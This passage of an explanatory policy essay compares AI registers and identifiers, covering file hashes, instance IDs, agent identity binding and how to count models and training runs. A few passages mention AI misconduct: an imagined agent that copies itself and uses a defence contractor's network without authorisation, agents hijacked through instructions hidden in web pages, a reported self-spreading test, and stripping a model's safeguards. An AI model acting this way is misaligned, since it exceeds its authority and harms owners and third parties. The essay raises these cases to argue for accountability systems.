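| EU high-risk database | System and provider | Uses listed in Annex III | Before sale or use | Provider's own reference | Most entries; policing and migration entries are closed |
| EU systemic-risk notification | Model | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of crossing, or of knowing it will | None prescribed | List of models |
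| China, algorithm filing | Algorithm in a service | Possible influence on public opinion | Within ten working days of launch | Filing number | Part of the filing |
| China, generative AI filing | Service and its model | The same, for public services | Before launch, in practice | Filing number | Model, company, date |
| New York RAISE Act | Firm | Model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Before developing, deploying or operating the model | None prescribed | List of firms |
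| California SB 53 | No register; firms publish reports on models | Same as New York; basic reports have no revenue test | At deployment | None | Frameworks and model reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | No register mentioned by The Paypers; frameworks and audits | Large developers | From the start of 2027 | None mentioned | Safety frameworks |
| US order of 2023, repealed | Training run and model | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for mainly biological data | From planning onwards | None | Nothing |

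### Could anyone match the entries?

An official could match companies across these lists today, though it would take some time. Matching models would mean relying on trade names and release dates, and there are no public entries for training runs.

Even matching company names across registers takes care. New York might list a parent company where the EU lists its Irish subsidiary, and the Chinese lists are in Chinese. The LEI, the company identifier described earlier, would solve most of this at little cost because large companies usually have one already, but none of these laws requires it.

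For models, the EU and New York thresholds are at least nested. Anything trained with more than New York's 10²⁶ FLOP has also passed the EU's 10²⁵, so a general-purpose model that brings its developer under New York's law should also be on the EU list if the developer sells it in the EU. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however, could be on the EU list but fall outside New York's law. The Chinese lists don't fit this order, because they can include a small chatbot with many users and omit a huge model that a developer uses only internally.

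The lists also cover different kinds of things. Suppose that the hospital with the faulty dosing system is in France. Its software would probably count as a medical device, which the EU registers in a separate database with its own identifiers. An investigator could find the product and its manufacturer there, but not the model it uses. Model 4 would be on the Commission's list of models with systemic risk. Nothing would link the two records, and the Commission's entry might not distinguish the version that the hospital used from the one that replaced it.

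McKernon and colleagues hoped that national registers would recognise one another's entries, so that a developer could file once for several countries. New York's law has a narrow version of this for incident reports, which lets the office accept compliance with federal reporting rules instead if they are at least as strict. The law has no equivalent for registration.

Better matching might not need new legislation. The New York State Senate text lets the office decide what the disclosure statement must contain, so the office could ask each company for its LEI and a list of its frontier models, including the names it uses for them in the EU. The office could also add a field for a shared model identifier to the incident form, but neither New York nor the EU issues one.

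## The case for identifiers computed from files or attached to running systems

New York and the EU wouldn't have to issue model identifiers if anyone with a model's files could compute one. Programmers already name files this way, and two people will compute the same name for the same file without coordinating. Some researchers would rather attach the identifier to each running system, because weights can't contact people or spend money until someone runs them.

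### Hashes

The file fingerprint in the specimen register is a cryptographic hash, which software can compute from a file of any length. The most common method, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters.

The software first pads the file and cuts it into blocks of 64 bytes. It starts with eight fixed numbers and mixes the first block into them, in 64 rounds of additions and bit shifts. It mixes the second block into the result, then the third, and so on to the end of the file. The hash is the final eight numbers, written one after another. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a change anywhere in the file affects everything after it.

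Two files that differ by a single bit are enough to show the effect. One contains only the character 0 and the other only the character 1.

| File contents | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9 |
| 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b |

The hashes agree in four of the 64 positions, about as often as two random strings would. Likewise, if a developer changes one weight in a real model with a trillion weights by the smallest possible amount, the new hash will look nothing like the old one. At two bytes per weight, such a model fills two terabytes, which a computer hashing a gigabyte per second can process in a little over half an hour.

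There are about 10⁷⁷ possible SHA-256 hashes, and no one has publicly shown two different files that share one, so matching hashes are extremely good evidence that two files are identical. Recovering a file from its hash is impractical, so a developer can publish the hash of secret weights without revealing the weights.

Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file it hosts, and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, stores model files under their hashes. Anyone who downloads a file can recompute its hash to check that the file has not been replaced or damaged. Large models come in dozens of files, so identifying the whole model requires a rule for combining their hashes, such as listing them in a fixed order and hashing the list. Two people who follow different rules will get different identifiers for the same model, so hashing requires a shared standard,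 though not an authority to assign identifiers.

A hash identifies a file, and one model can exist as many files. Saving the same weights in another file format or editing a note in the file's header changes the hash, even though the model would give exactly the same answers. Hashes also don't show who trained a model, how much compute they used, or whether two models are related.

### Names that publishers assign

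A package URL gives the location of a piece of software in a standard form. For a model that Example AI had shared on Hugging Face, it might read pkg:huggingface/example-ai/model-4, followed by an @ sign and a version code. The version code is a hash that the site's version-control software computes from the files. Hugging Face only has to make sure that no two users have the same account name. Security teams use package URLs to check whether software they rely on appears in databases of known flaws. However, a package URL stops working once the publisher deletes the model, and a copy on another site has a different package URL.

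A software bill of materials lists the components of a product. The two main formats are SPDX, which ISO and IEC adopted as a standard in 2021, and CycloneDX, which the standards body Ecma International adopted in 2024. Neither has a registration authority, because each supplier writes its own bill. CycloneDX has had an entry type for machine-learning models since 2023 and can list the models from which another model descends. In 2024, SPDX added fields for AI, including ones for a model's type, training and energy use, and a way to link a model to its training data. Both formats can hold hashes and package URLs.

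Companies mostly use software bills of materials to find which of their products contain a component with a newly discovered fault. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of many digital products to produce one from December 2027. A bill from the supplier of the hospital's dosing software could have named the model the software used. But if the supplier used Model 4 over the internet and never held the weights, it could enter only the trade name and the developer's version label.

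A DOI is assigned through a hierarchy rather than computed from a file. A foundation appoints agencies, and an agency gives each repository a prefix. The main benefit is permanence. On Hugging Face, for example, users must ask staff to delete or rename a model that has a DOI. But anyone can copy a DOI into a document or web page, and *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no reliable way to verify an entity's claim that a particular DOI belongs to it.

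### Weights that stay secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private and let customers use the models over the internet. Outsiders therefore have no file to hash and no public repository to identify with a package URL, and a DOI could lead only to a page that describes the model. These identifiers work best for openly shared models, but a register of frontier models would leave out most of those.

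A developer could get part of the benefit by publishing a hash on the day it released a model. If a court later ordered it to hand over the weights, an expert could recompute the hash, and the developer could not pass off a different file as the original. The hash would prove which file the developer had on release day, but not which file its servers were running on the day of an accident. Establishing that would require tests on the served model. A company that compresses a model differently for different chips may also be serving several files under one name at once.

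Another organisation should hold a dated copy of the hash, as with any entry that a developer keeps for itself. So for secret weights, hashes probably work better as a field in a register than as a replacement for one.

### IDs for single instances

Chan and colleagues want identifiers for instances rather than models. They compare an instance to an individual Boeing 747, whose tail number can be used to look up its maintenance and accident history. Two instances with the same weights can behave very differently if they received different instructions or if an attacker hijacked one of them.

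In their definition, an instance corresponds to one user and one context window, the text the model takes into account when it answers. A chat session is the simplest example. An ID consists of an identifier and attributes, which are facts about the instance or links to them. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, like the type code and serial number in a phone's IMEI. The suggested attributes are a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

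The deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its users, issues the ID. It can do this automatically when someone opens a new chat, but other cases need rules:

- a saved session that the user reopens keeps its ID, so that its history stays attached;
- when a user has the system answer the same question again, the new branch gets its own ID with a link to the original;
- when software combines several instances into one, the combination gets a new ID with links to its parts;
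- a system that has had further training gets a new system identifier, linked to the old one.

The system identifier should also change if the deployer swaps the underlying model. Under this rule, the log at the hospital with the dosing fault would have shown when the product started running on different weights.

An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. An attacker might alter the ID on its way to the recipient, which encrypted connections prevent. An attacker might also forge an ID and attribute it to a reputable deployer. Digital signatures expose the forgery because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. Finally, an attacker might take a genuine ID and attach it to another instance. To counter this, the deployer can tie the ID cryptographically to each output, as some camera and software makers already do with records of where an image came from. Even a genuine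 ID may contain mistakes. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

Users and deployers have little reason to present an ID unless someone asks for it. Chan and colleagues expect the demand to come from governments, which could require banks to ask for IDs before large transactions, and from online services, which could slow or restrict agents that lack one. They compare this with website encryption, which became normal without a central enforcer after browsers started warning people about unencrypted sites. For now they recommend only limited trials, mainly where AI systems move money or contact people, and they would not shut out instances without IDs.

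### Finding someone to answer for an agent

An instance ID leads to a session and a deployer, but not necessarily to anyone a court can hold responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a separate step called "identity binding", which means checking who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Similarly, anyone can read a car's number plate, but only certain authorities can look up the owner.

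A third option, a certificate about the agent's behaviour, is less dependable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a study which found that websites with a privacy seal sold by a company then called TRUSTe were less trustworthy than websites without it.

In 2026, lawyers and governments produced many proposals for binding agents to people. Most of them still require a register, but it lists agents, their owners or their providers rather than models.

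*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an imaginary householder who asks an AI app to speed up the internet connection. The app makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' systems, and three months later the FBI calls about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. The decision came from something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which no one will claim. "Thin" identity would link such an action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity would distinguish the AIs from one another, so that the law could penalise the one that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both, since agents will increasingly make decisions that no human has reviewed.

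Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Every official act would need a digital certificate unique to the company, so it could always be traced to the owners. The law wouldn't have to decide how many AIs were inside. They argue that AIs in control of an A-corp would want to protect its money for their own goals and would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, so each company would come to act as a single agent. Nobody has yet been able to test this prediction about how AIs will respond to incentives. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill of this kind and that a similar proposal was made in Delaware in July. They doubt that such companies are necessary, because existing law can already hold people responsible for their agents, and they worry that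 owners would use an A-corp to escape liability.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) also borrows from company law but proposes three levels of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records further attributes, which *Law at the Speed of AI* lists as the agent's function, responsible deployer, data permissions and degree of autonomy. In return, the deployer gets legal protection, including limited liability, which a court could set aside in cases of abuse. For full registration, the deployer must also post a bond to cover losses and accept a contract for settling disputes that both people and software can read. A blockchain would hold the register.

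Werbach expects the scheme to sustain itself without government mandates, because the records would let insurers price the risk and insurance would attract more registrations. The LEI's dependence on mandates gives some reason to doubt this. Limited liability is a stronger incentive than any the LEI offered, but only legislators or courts can grant it, so the scheme would still depend on the state even if it could work without a mandate.

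Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a design from an August 2026 workshop of 25 specialists that would require no new law or public body. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which records the legal person behind it and issues a pseudonymous identifier. A shop that deals with the agent can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile, depending on how much is at stake. The profile would contain an "agent bill of materials", including the AI models the agent uses and the evaluations they have been through. To list these models, the registry would need a dependable name for each one, as would ITU-T's project on agent identity.

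*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a stricter scheme, in which every agent that does anything of consequence would be registered at its creation and tied to a legal person, and other parties would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Software would also check each important act against the agent's recorded authority before allowing it. The company Nooriam develops the protocols for this scheme and would presumably gain from its adoption.

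Several governments have started on parts of this. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced "AI ID codes" for agents that act for people and organisations. The code could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing documents or making payments up to a fixed sum, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*. DigiconAsia lists enforcement, liability and timing among the open questions. In the United States, the Senate bill S. 5051 would have the Federal Trade Commission register agent providers, who would certify that they meet privacy, security and data-use duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that large platforms would have to let registered agents work on their services. This would give providers a commercial reason to register, which the New York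 law doesn't give developers.

Companies are already setting up private registers. The credit-rating company Experian launched one in April 2026 that scores AI agents on their behaviour, according to theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*.

### One scam, three identifiers

Chan and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. Suppose this happens in March 2028 and the agent runs on Model 4, which Example AI still owns. The agent creates fifty sub-agents, of which thirty also run on Model 4 and twenty run on an openly available model at a second deployer. One of the thirty persuades a retired teacher to transfer her savings.

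If the telephone company's records contained only the model number, FM00041231, an investigator could look up the owner and find out whether anyone had tested if the model would help with fraud. If scam reports about many different users gave the same number, that would suggest weak safeguards. But a million people might have used Model 4 that day, and the number wouldn't help the investigator find the right one. The calls from the second deployer would seem unrelated, because they would have a different model number or none.

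A file hash would help little with the thirty calls, because Example AI has never published the weights, but it could help with the other twenty. If the second deployer's file had the same hash as the public version, the scammer had used the model as its developer released it. If the hash matched nothing public, someone had altered or converted the file, possibly to stop it refusing criminal requests. Either way, the investigator wouldn't learn who made the calls, since anybody can download an open model.

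An instance ID in the call record would identify the deployer and the session. With a warrant, the investigator could get the deployer's logs, follow the link from the sub-agent to the agent that created it, and find the user's account and the other 49 callers. The account might be in a false name unless the deployer had checked the user's identity. The investigator couldn't tell from the session alone whether Model 4 was unusually easy to misuse, and would need the model number to compare this case with others.

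Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police could often trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so in a case like this the IDs might only save time. The method also fails if the scammer uses a deployer that doesn't issue IDs, unless the telephone company refuses calls from agents without them.

### Objections and replies

#### Privacy

An identifier contains nothing about the user, but its recipients can build up a record. Shops could log an agent's ID at each visit, as advertisers do with cookies, and years of these logs would give a detailed picture of the user's life. Chan and colleagues also worry about hackers or overreaching governments obtaining a deployer's list of IDs and users. They would attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high, and show it only to those entitled to see it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* accepts that some uses of agents, such as whistleblowing,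 may be better without identity binding.

The identifiers from the August workshop are "pairwise", which normally means that an agent shows a different one to each party it deals with. This prevents two shops from linking their records of the same customer. It also prevents two victims from discovering that the same agent harmed them both, although making that discovery possible was one of the main benefits of an instance ID. Only the registry could make the connection, which makes it more useful to investigators but also more attractive to thieves. Workshop participants proposed storing sensitive data separately with a neutral third party, which would release it only through due legal process.

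#### Stolen and borrowed IDs

Signatures make an ID hard to forge, but criminals can steal the signing key, break into the organisation that vouches for the ID, or borrow one from a willing owner. They can also hijack the agent itself, for example with instructions hidden in a web page, so that it works for them under its owner's name. An innocent owner can then suffer for someone else's actions, as happens when an operator blocks the number of a cloned phone. Because an innocent person may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system was wrong, Chan and colleagues say that investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

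*Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a working draft published through the internet standards body IETF, would tie each identity to a secret key that the manufacturer burns into a chip and nobody can copy. Someone would then need a thousand devices to create a thousand fake identities, which would deter people from faking agents in bulk. The scheme wouldn't stop anyone from hijacking a real agent, and it may be awkward for an honest user whose agent needs fifty short-lived helpers in a data centre.

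#### Sheer numbers

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites figures showing that companies have more than 80 software accounts and credentials for every human one. A registry whose staff read applications could not keep up with agents that exist for less than a second.

Unique identifiers are easy to generate. If every deployer gave each instance a random 128-bit number, the chance of any duplicate among a trillion instances would be about one in 700 trillion, without anyone keeping a central list. Checking who is responsible takes more work, but it doesn't have to happen for every instance. A deployer can verify a customer once and let software link all of that customer's agents to that verification. For people who run agents on their own computers, Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites automatically. Hadfield,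 Hendrycks and Wu would ask for more proof only when an agent did something consequential, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. They want a system that works for agents that last 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

#### Opting out

People who download an open model can run agents without a deployer, and criminals have a strong reason to do so. The usual reply is that an agent without an ID can do little harm if banks, telephone companies and cloud providers refuse to serve it. *Law at the Speed of AI* extends this argument to agents that copy themselves from computer to computer. In a test by Anthropic's researchers, an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. Registration would not protect machines from such break-ins, but a copy without credentials could not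 openly buy computing time or sell its work.

The threat of refusing service to unidentified agents gets stronger as more businesses take part. At the beginning, a business that turns them away mostly loses customers to competitors. Businesses must also be able to tell when they are dealing with an agent. If AI systems can pass for human, agents without IDs will pretend to be people, and the only way to keep them out will be to ask people for proof too.

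## Whether a model or a training run is one countable thing

Anyone who issues identifiers for AI needs a rule for deciding when two models or training runs count as the same one. Telephone companies and phone makers rarely face this problem, because a line ends at one place in one network and a handset stays the same handset when its owner replaces the battery or updates the software. AI developers, however, can make a new model by averaging the weights of two existing ones.

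### One run, counted four ways

A fictitious company, Example AI, pretrains Model 5, which has 10¹² weights, on 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run stops twice. The first time, some chips fail and the engineers resume from a checkpoint a few hours old. The second time, the model's errors start to grow for no clear reason, so the engineers return to a checkpoint from several days earlier, change a setting and carry on. The repeated work comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The software saves 200 checkpoints, and the company keeps six, including the last.

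From the last checkpoint, the company makes a family of models:

- Chat, an assistant, with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training;
- Code, for programmers, with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP;
- Clinic, for hospitals, with 10²⁴ FLOP;
- a compressed Chat, which stores each weight less precisely and runs under the same name at busy times;
- a merged Chat, made by averaging the weights of Chat and Code, which later replaces Chat under the same name;
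- Mini, which has only 2 × 10¹⁰ weights, starts from random ones and learns to imitate Chat from 2 × 10¹² tokens of its answers.

Training Mini takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Engineers call this kind of imitation distillation.

A register could count these objects by file, with one entry for each set of weights the company keeps. It could use a single entry to cover a pretraining run and everything made from its weights, or have one entry for each commercial name. Or it could count by compute, adding a first entry when a large pretraining run ends and another whenever a model has had at least 10²⁵ FLOP of training since the entry it descends from.

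| Object | By file | By pretraining run | By commercial name | By compute since the last entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six kept checkpoints | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compressed Chat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged Chat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mini | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Even these totals depend on further choices. Counting the 194 deleted checkpoints brings the number of files to 206, and treating each restart as a new run raises the number of pretraining runs from two to four. The number of names, currently four, could also change if the marketing department adds or drops one.

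Training runs are no easier to count. If a run is any computation that sets or changes weights, the example contains seven: the pretraining, three rounds of further training, the training of Mini, the compression and the merge. Counting the two restarts as separate runs could make it nine. Counting only runs that meet a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, like the one in the specimen register, leaves three.

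The best rule depends on what people want to know. Suppose Clinic starts giving wrong doses. The hospital could use a file number to identify exactly which weights it had used. Under the pretraining rule, Clinic would share its number with Chat and Code, so nobody could tell from the number which of them had failed. Under the compute rule, Clinic would have no entry of its own because its further training used too little compute, even though that training may well have caused the fault. The commercial name would identify Clinic but would not show when the merged weights replaced the old ones in Chat.

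The pretraining rule is much better for an official who wants to count the companies training very large models, because twelve entries for one project would be a nuisance.

### The EU's answer

The EU has had to choose a rule for what counts as one model because its AI Act puts duties on the provider of each general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that distillation, compression and merging make it hard to say where one model ends. They therefore define "model" broadly. A model begins at the start of its large pretraining run and remains the same model whatever its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release.

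Chat, Code, Clinic and the two variants of Chat would therefore count as one model. Mini is a less certain case. The company used Model 5 to help make it, but Mini began from random weights and had its own training run.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's preliminary guidelines treated a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model if it took more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The further training of Chat, Code and Clinic was well above that threshold in each case, so the preliminary guidelines would have counted four models where the later ones count one.

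The broad definition suits the duties attached to it. A provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's life and keep assessing the risks of the riskiest models. If each update counted as a new model, the provider would have to repeat its paperwork each time, and it might claim that its duties for the previous version had ended.

#### When somebody else modifies the model

A different rule applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. It becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, stresses that this threshold never applies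 to the original provider.

The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed figure would have treated people who modify large models more strictly. It picked a large fraction because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. The new provider's documentation only has to cover the modification.

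If the outsider doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Suppose another company had licensed Model 5's pretrained weights and done the further training itself. A third of the original compute is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Who does the further training | Clinic, 10²⁴ FLOP | Chat, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Code, 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
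|---|---|---|---|
| Example AI | Same model | Same model | Same model |
| An outsider who knows the original compute | No new provider | No new provider | No new provider |
| An outsider who can't find it out | No new provider | New provider | New provider |

An outsider who doesn't know how much compute Example AI used faces a threshold almost ten times lower, so Example AI could spare its customers a good deal of regulation by disclosing the figure. The figure would still be rough, because the guidelines let providers misjudge their compute by 30%. Example AI could report in good faith anything from about 7.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.37 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the threshold, a third of the reported figure, would then fall between about 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

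More seriously, a small modification can matter a great deal. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with very little compute. Modifying Model 5 so that it would help anyone with a cyberattack might therefore take far less compute than the fraction. The Commission could still treat the change as significant under its underlying test, since the fraction is only an indication, but someone would first have to notice the model and examine it.

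The Commission concedes that few modifications currently exceed the one-third threshold, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines explain how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

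The Act's rule for AI systems is separate from its rule for models. A provider may have new duties after a "substantial modification" of a system. A company can also move a system into a stricter category by putting it to a new use, without changing the weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the guidelines on these modifications were still in preparation.

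The EU rules are reasonable ways to decide who is responsible, but a hospital can't determine from them which version it used, because one "model" may cover years of different weights.

#### What counts as training

Developers also need to know which operations to count before they can apply any compute threshold. The Commission has answered several questions about this, and some of its answers have strange effects on Model 5's family.

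The provider of a model like Mini doesn't have to count the compute that trained the parent model, but it does have to count the compute that generated private training data, including data it threw away. Suppose Example AI generated 8 × 10¹² tokens of answers, four times as many as it used. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so with Chat's 10¹² weights this comes to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times the compute used to train Mini. Counting it puts Mini over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If Example AI made the answers public, it wouldn't have to count them, and Mini's total would drop to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP even though its weights were the same.

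For a merged model, the provider has to include the compute used to train the weights it combined. Merged Chat inherits 1.32 × 10²⁶ FLOP if Example AI counts the shared pretraining once, and 2.28 × 10²⁶ if it adds the totals for Chat and Code. The paragraph on merging doesn't specify which method is right. If the fictitious register adopted the Commission's accounting, Mini and merged Chat would both need entries, raising the number of objects under its compute rule from three to five.

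The Commission's list doesn't include restarts. Counting the work repeated after restarts raises Clinic's total from 9.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which moves it from below the American thresholds to above them.

### Whether compute still picks out the right models

Lawmakers chose training compute for good reasons. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. Regulators can define, measure and verify it fairly easily, and a high threshold spares small developers. The Commission favours compute because it reflects both model size and the amount of data in one number, though it calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

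Caputo (2025) describes why this suited pretraining in particular. Regulators could track companies' resources to see which were scaling up, and could roughly predict how capable the next model would be from what went into it, which would give them time to prepare. But in early 2025 Caputo saw growing evidence that progress through ever-larger pretraining runs was ending, which would leave regulations that relied on it with little basis.

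Even if pretraining hasn't stalled, the criticism holds as long as capability also comes from elsewhere, and there is good evidence that it does. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning (rewards for good results) to reason at length before it answers. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, o1 did much better than other frontier models, especially at mathematics and programming, and a small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at programming. A Microsoft paper suggested that o1-mini had about 100 billion weights, though Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this may be wrong. A model of that size would need around 170 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as many as in the trillion-weight example at the beginning, so o1-mini almost certainly fell short of that threshold.

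Ball and Ramakrishnan also report an early 2025 estimate that post-training had grown from roughly 1% of training compute to between 10% and 20%. Many observers expected the share to rise. For Code, the share is exactly 20%.

Computation during use is even harder to fit into a register. If Chat writes 1,000 tokens before answering, it performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. If the operator lets it write 100,000 tokens, it performs a hundred times as many and will probably do better on a difficult problem. The file, its hash and its training compute are the same in both cases. An operator can also run hundreds of small models together on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that these are less dangerous than a single large model just because each took less compute to train.

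Caputo's remedy is to count all compute, including the compute used to answer questions. The simplest version would measure a model's popularity instead of its capability. Mini needs about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so if its customers used a trillion tokens a day, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 250 days without becoming more capable. Compute per task would be a better measure, but operators can change it from one question to the next, so it belongs in a record of the instance or service and not in an entry for the weights.

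A law could refer to capability directly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to commission a definition of frontier models that is based on risk-relevant capabilities and updated over time. The EU's AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if discovering a dangerous capability triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for one. They add that experts still disagree about how to measure such capabilities, which may also appear in the middle of training.

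Training compute is therefore useful only for identifying companies that probably have to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed the current thresholds, but they worry more that too many lesser models will too. The drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice shared the concern about scope, writing in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. A threshold can be somewhat wrong and still produce a sensible list of companies to contact. Compute is useless for deciding whether two models are the same, because two different models can take the same amount to train, and two versions of one model can behave differently after almost no additional compute.

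### The case for registering firms

Ball concludes that "the AI model" is the wrong unit. He writes that developers already update their models' weights almost every week, sometimes as an announced improvement and sometimes as the equivalent of a bug fix. Researchers are also working on continual learning, in which a model's weights would keep changing while people used it. The company, by contrast, is a legal concept that has lasted for centuries and will probably outlast the current way of building AI. A register of firms would have a single entry for Example AI, however many files it had produced.

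Ball and Ramakrishnan developed the argument a few months later by comparing frontier developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because a pill doesn't normally get more dangerous after it leaves the factory, even if something goes wrong at the company, but a financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails. AI looks more like the financial product, since its safety depends on how the company monitors its use, fixes weaknesses and guards its systems every day.

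Some risks don't involve a particular model, such as a spy stealing an idea for a much more efficient training method or a saboteur getting a job on the security team. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a skilled agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and the other is a weak model that knows about them. An official who examined their registry entries separately might see nothing wrong with either.

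Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general AI. A covered company would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it found in the systems it was training, storing or running. Between those reports, it would also disclose big decisions, whether it described them as releasing a new model or changing an old one, so the law would not depend on where one model ends and another begins.

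Unlike New York's revenue test, a spending test would cover a company that trained enormous models and sold nothing. A company might try to avoid it by spreading its spending over several subsidiaries, so it can be unclear what counts as one company, too. But courts and regulators have long treated related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think such tricks would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

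They admit that the approach would miss dangerous models from smaller companies if the necessary capabilities ever spread that far, and they have no good answer to this. They claim that the law should decide whom to regulate by looking at firms, but they would still keep some rules about models.

This approach has influenced the American debate. Lawfare describes a design, under active consideration inside the executive branch, for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. The organisation would need a membership list, which would be a register of firms.

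#### What a register of firms leaves out

Ball and Ramakrishnan have the stronger argument about whom to regulate, but it doesn't follow that models don't need names. A testing institute tests a particular set of weights with particular settings, so "Example AI passed" would be a meaningless result. The hospital with the faulty Clinic already knows which company to call, but not whether the weights changed after the test.

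*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says the legal question after an accident will be "Which AI did it?" A new kind of company, such as the A-corp described earlier, might settle who pays, but it wouldn't alert other users of the same weights that they had a problem.

A register of firms also doesn't track weights after a developer sells or publishes them. If someone finds a fault in an open model that 400 other companies have adapted, the original developer's entry doesn't identify any of the adaptations.

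Ball and Ramakrishnan's own scheme needs names for models. Each developer would publish a specification of how its systems should behave, and would ensure that an up-to-date specification covered every model available to the public. The developer could decide where one model ends and another begins. That works for a specification, but it brings back the problem of "Model 4" when someone tries to match an incident to a test.

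The two kinds of register are compatible. A government could use the list of firms to decide who has duties, and require those firms to put a fixed identifier for the weights on every evaluation and incident report. It would still need a rule for when to issue a new identifier.

### What a parent field can do

The obvious compromise is a hierarchical identifier that gives the company first, then the pretraining run, then the version, much as a phone's IMEI gives the type before the unit. Chat might be 7.5.1, where 7 is Example AI, 5 is the run and 1 is the version. Its compressed version might be 7.5.1.1.

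A tree can't represent the merged Chat, because every object in a tree has one parent and the merged model has two. If those parents came from different companies, even the first number in its identifier would be in dispute. Mini is also hard to place, because it inherited no weights from Chat but learned nearly everything from it. And if Example AI sold Chat, the 7 at the front of Chat's identifier would be out of date.

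It would work better to give each object a plain number with no meaning and to record its ancestry in separate fields. Here is the same family, without the earlier checkpoints:

| Number | Object | Weights from | Learned from the outputs of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last pretraining checkpoint | Random start | None |
| 2 | Chat | 1 | None |
| 3 | Code | 1 | None |
| 4 | Clinic | 1 | None |
| 5 | Compressed Chat | 2 | None |
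| 6 | Merged Chat | 2 and 3 | None |
| 7 | Mini | Random start | 2 |

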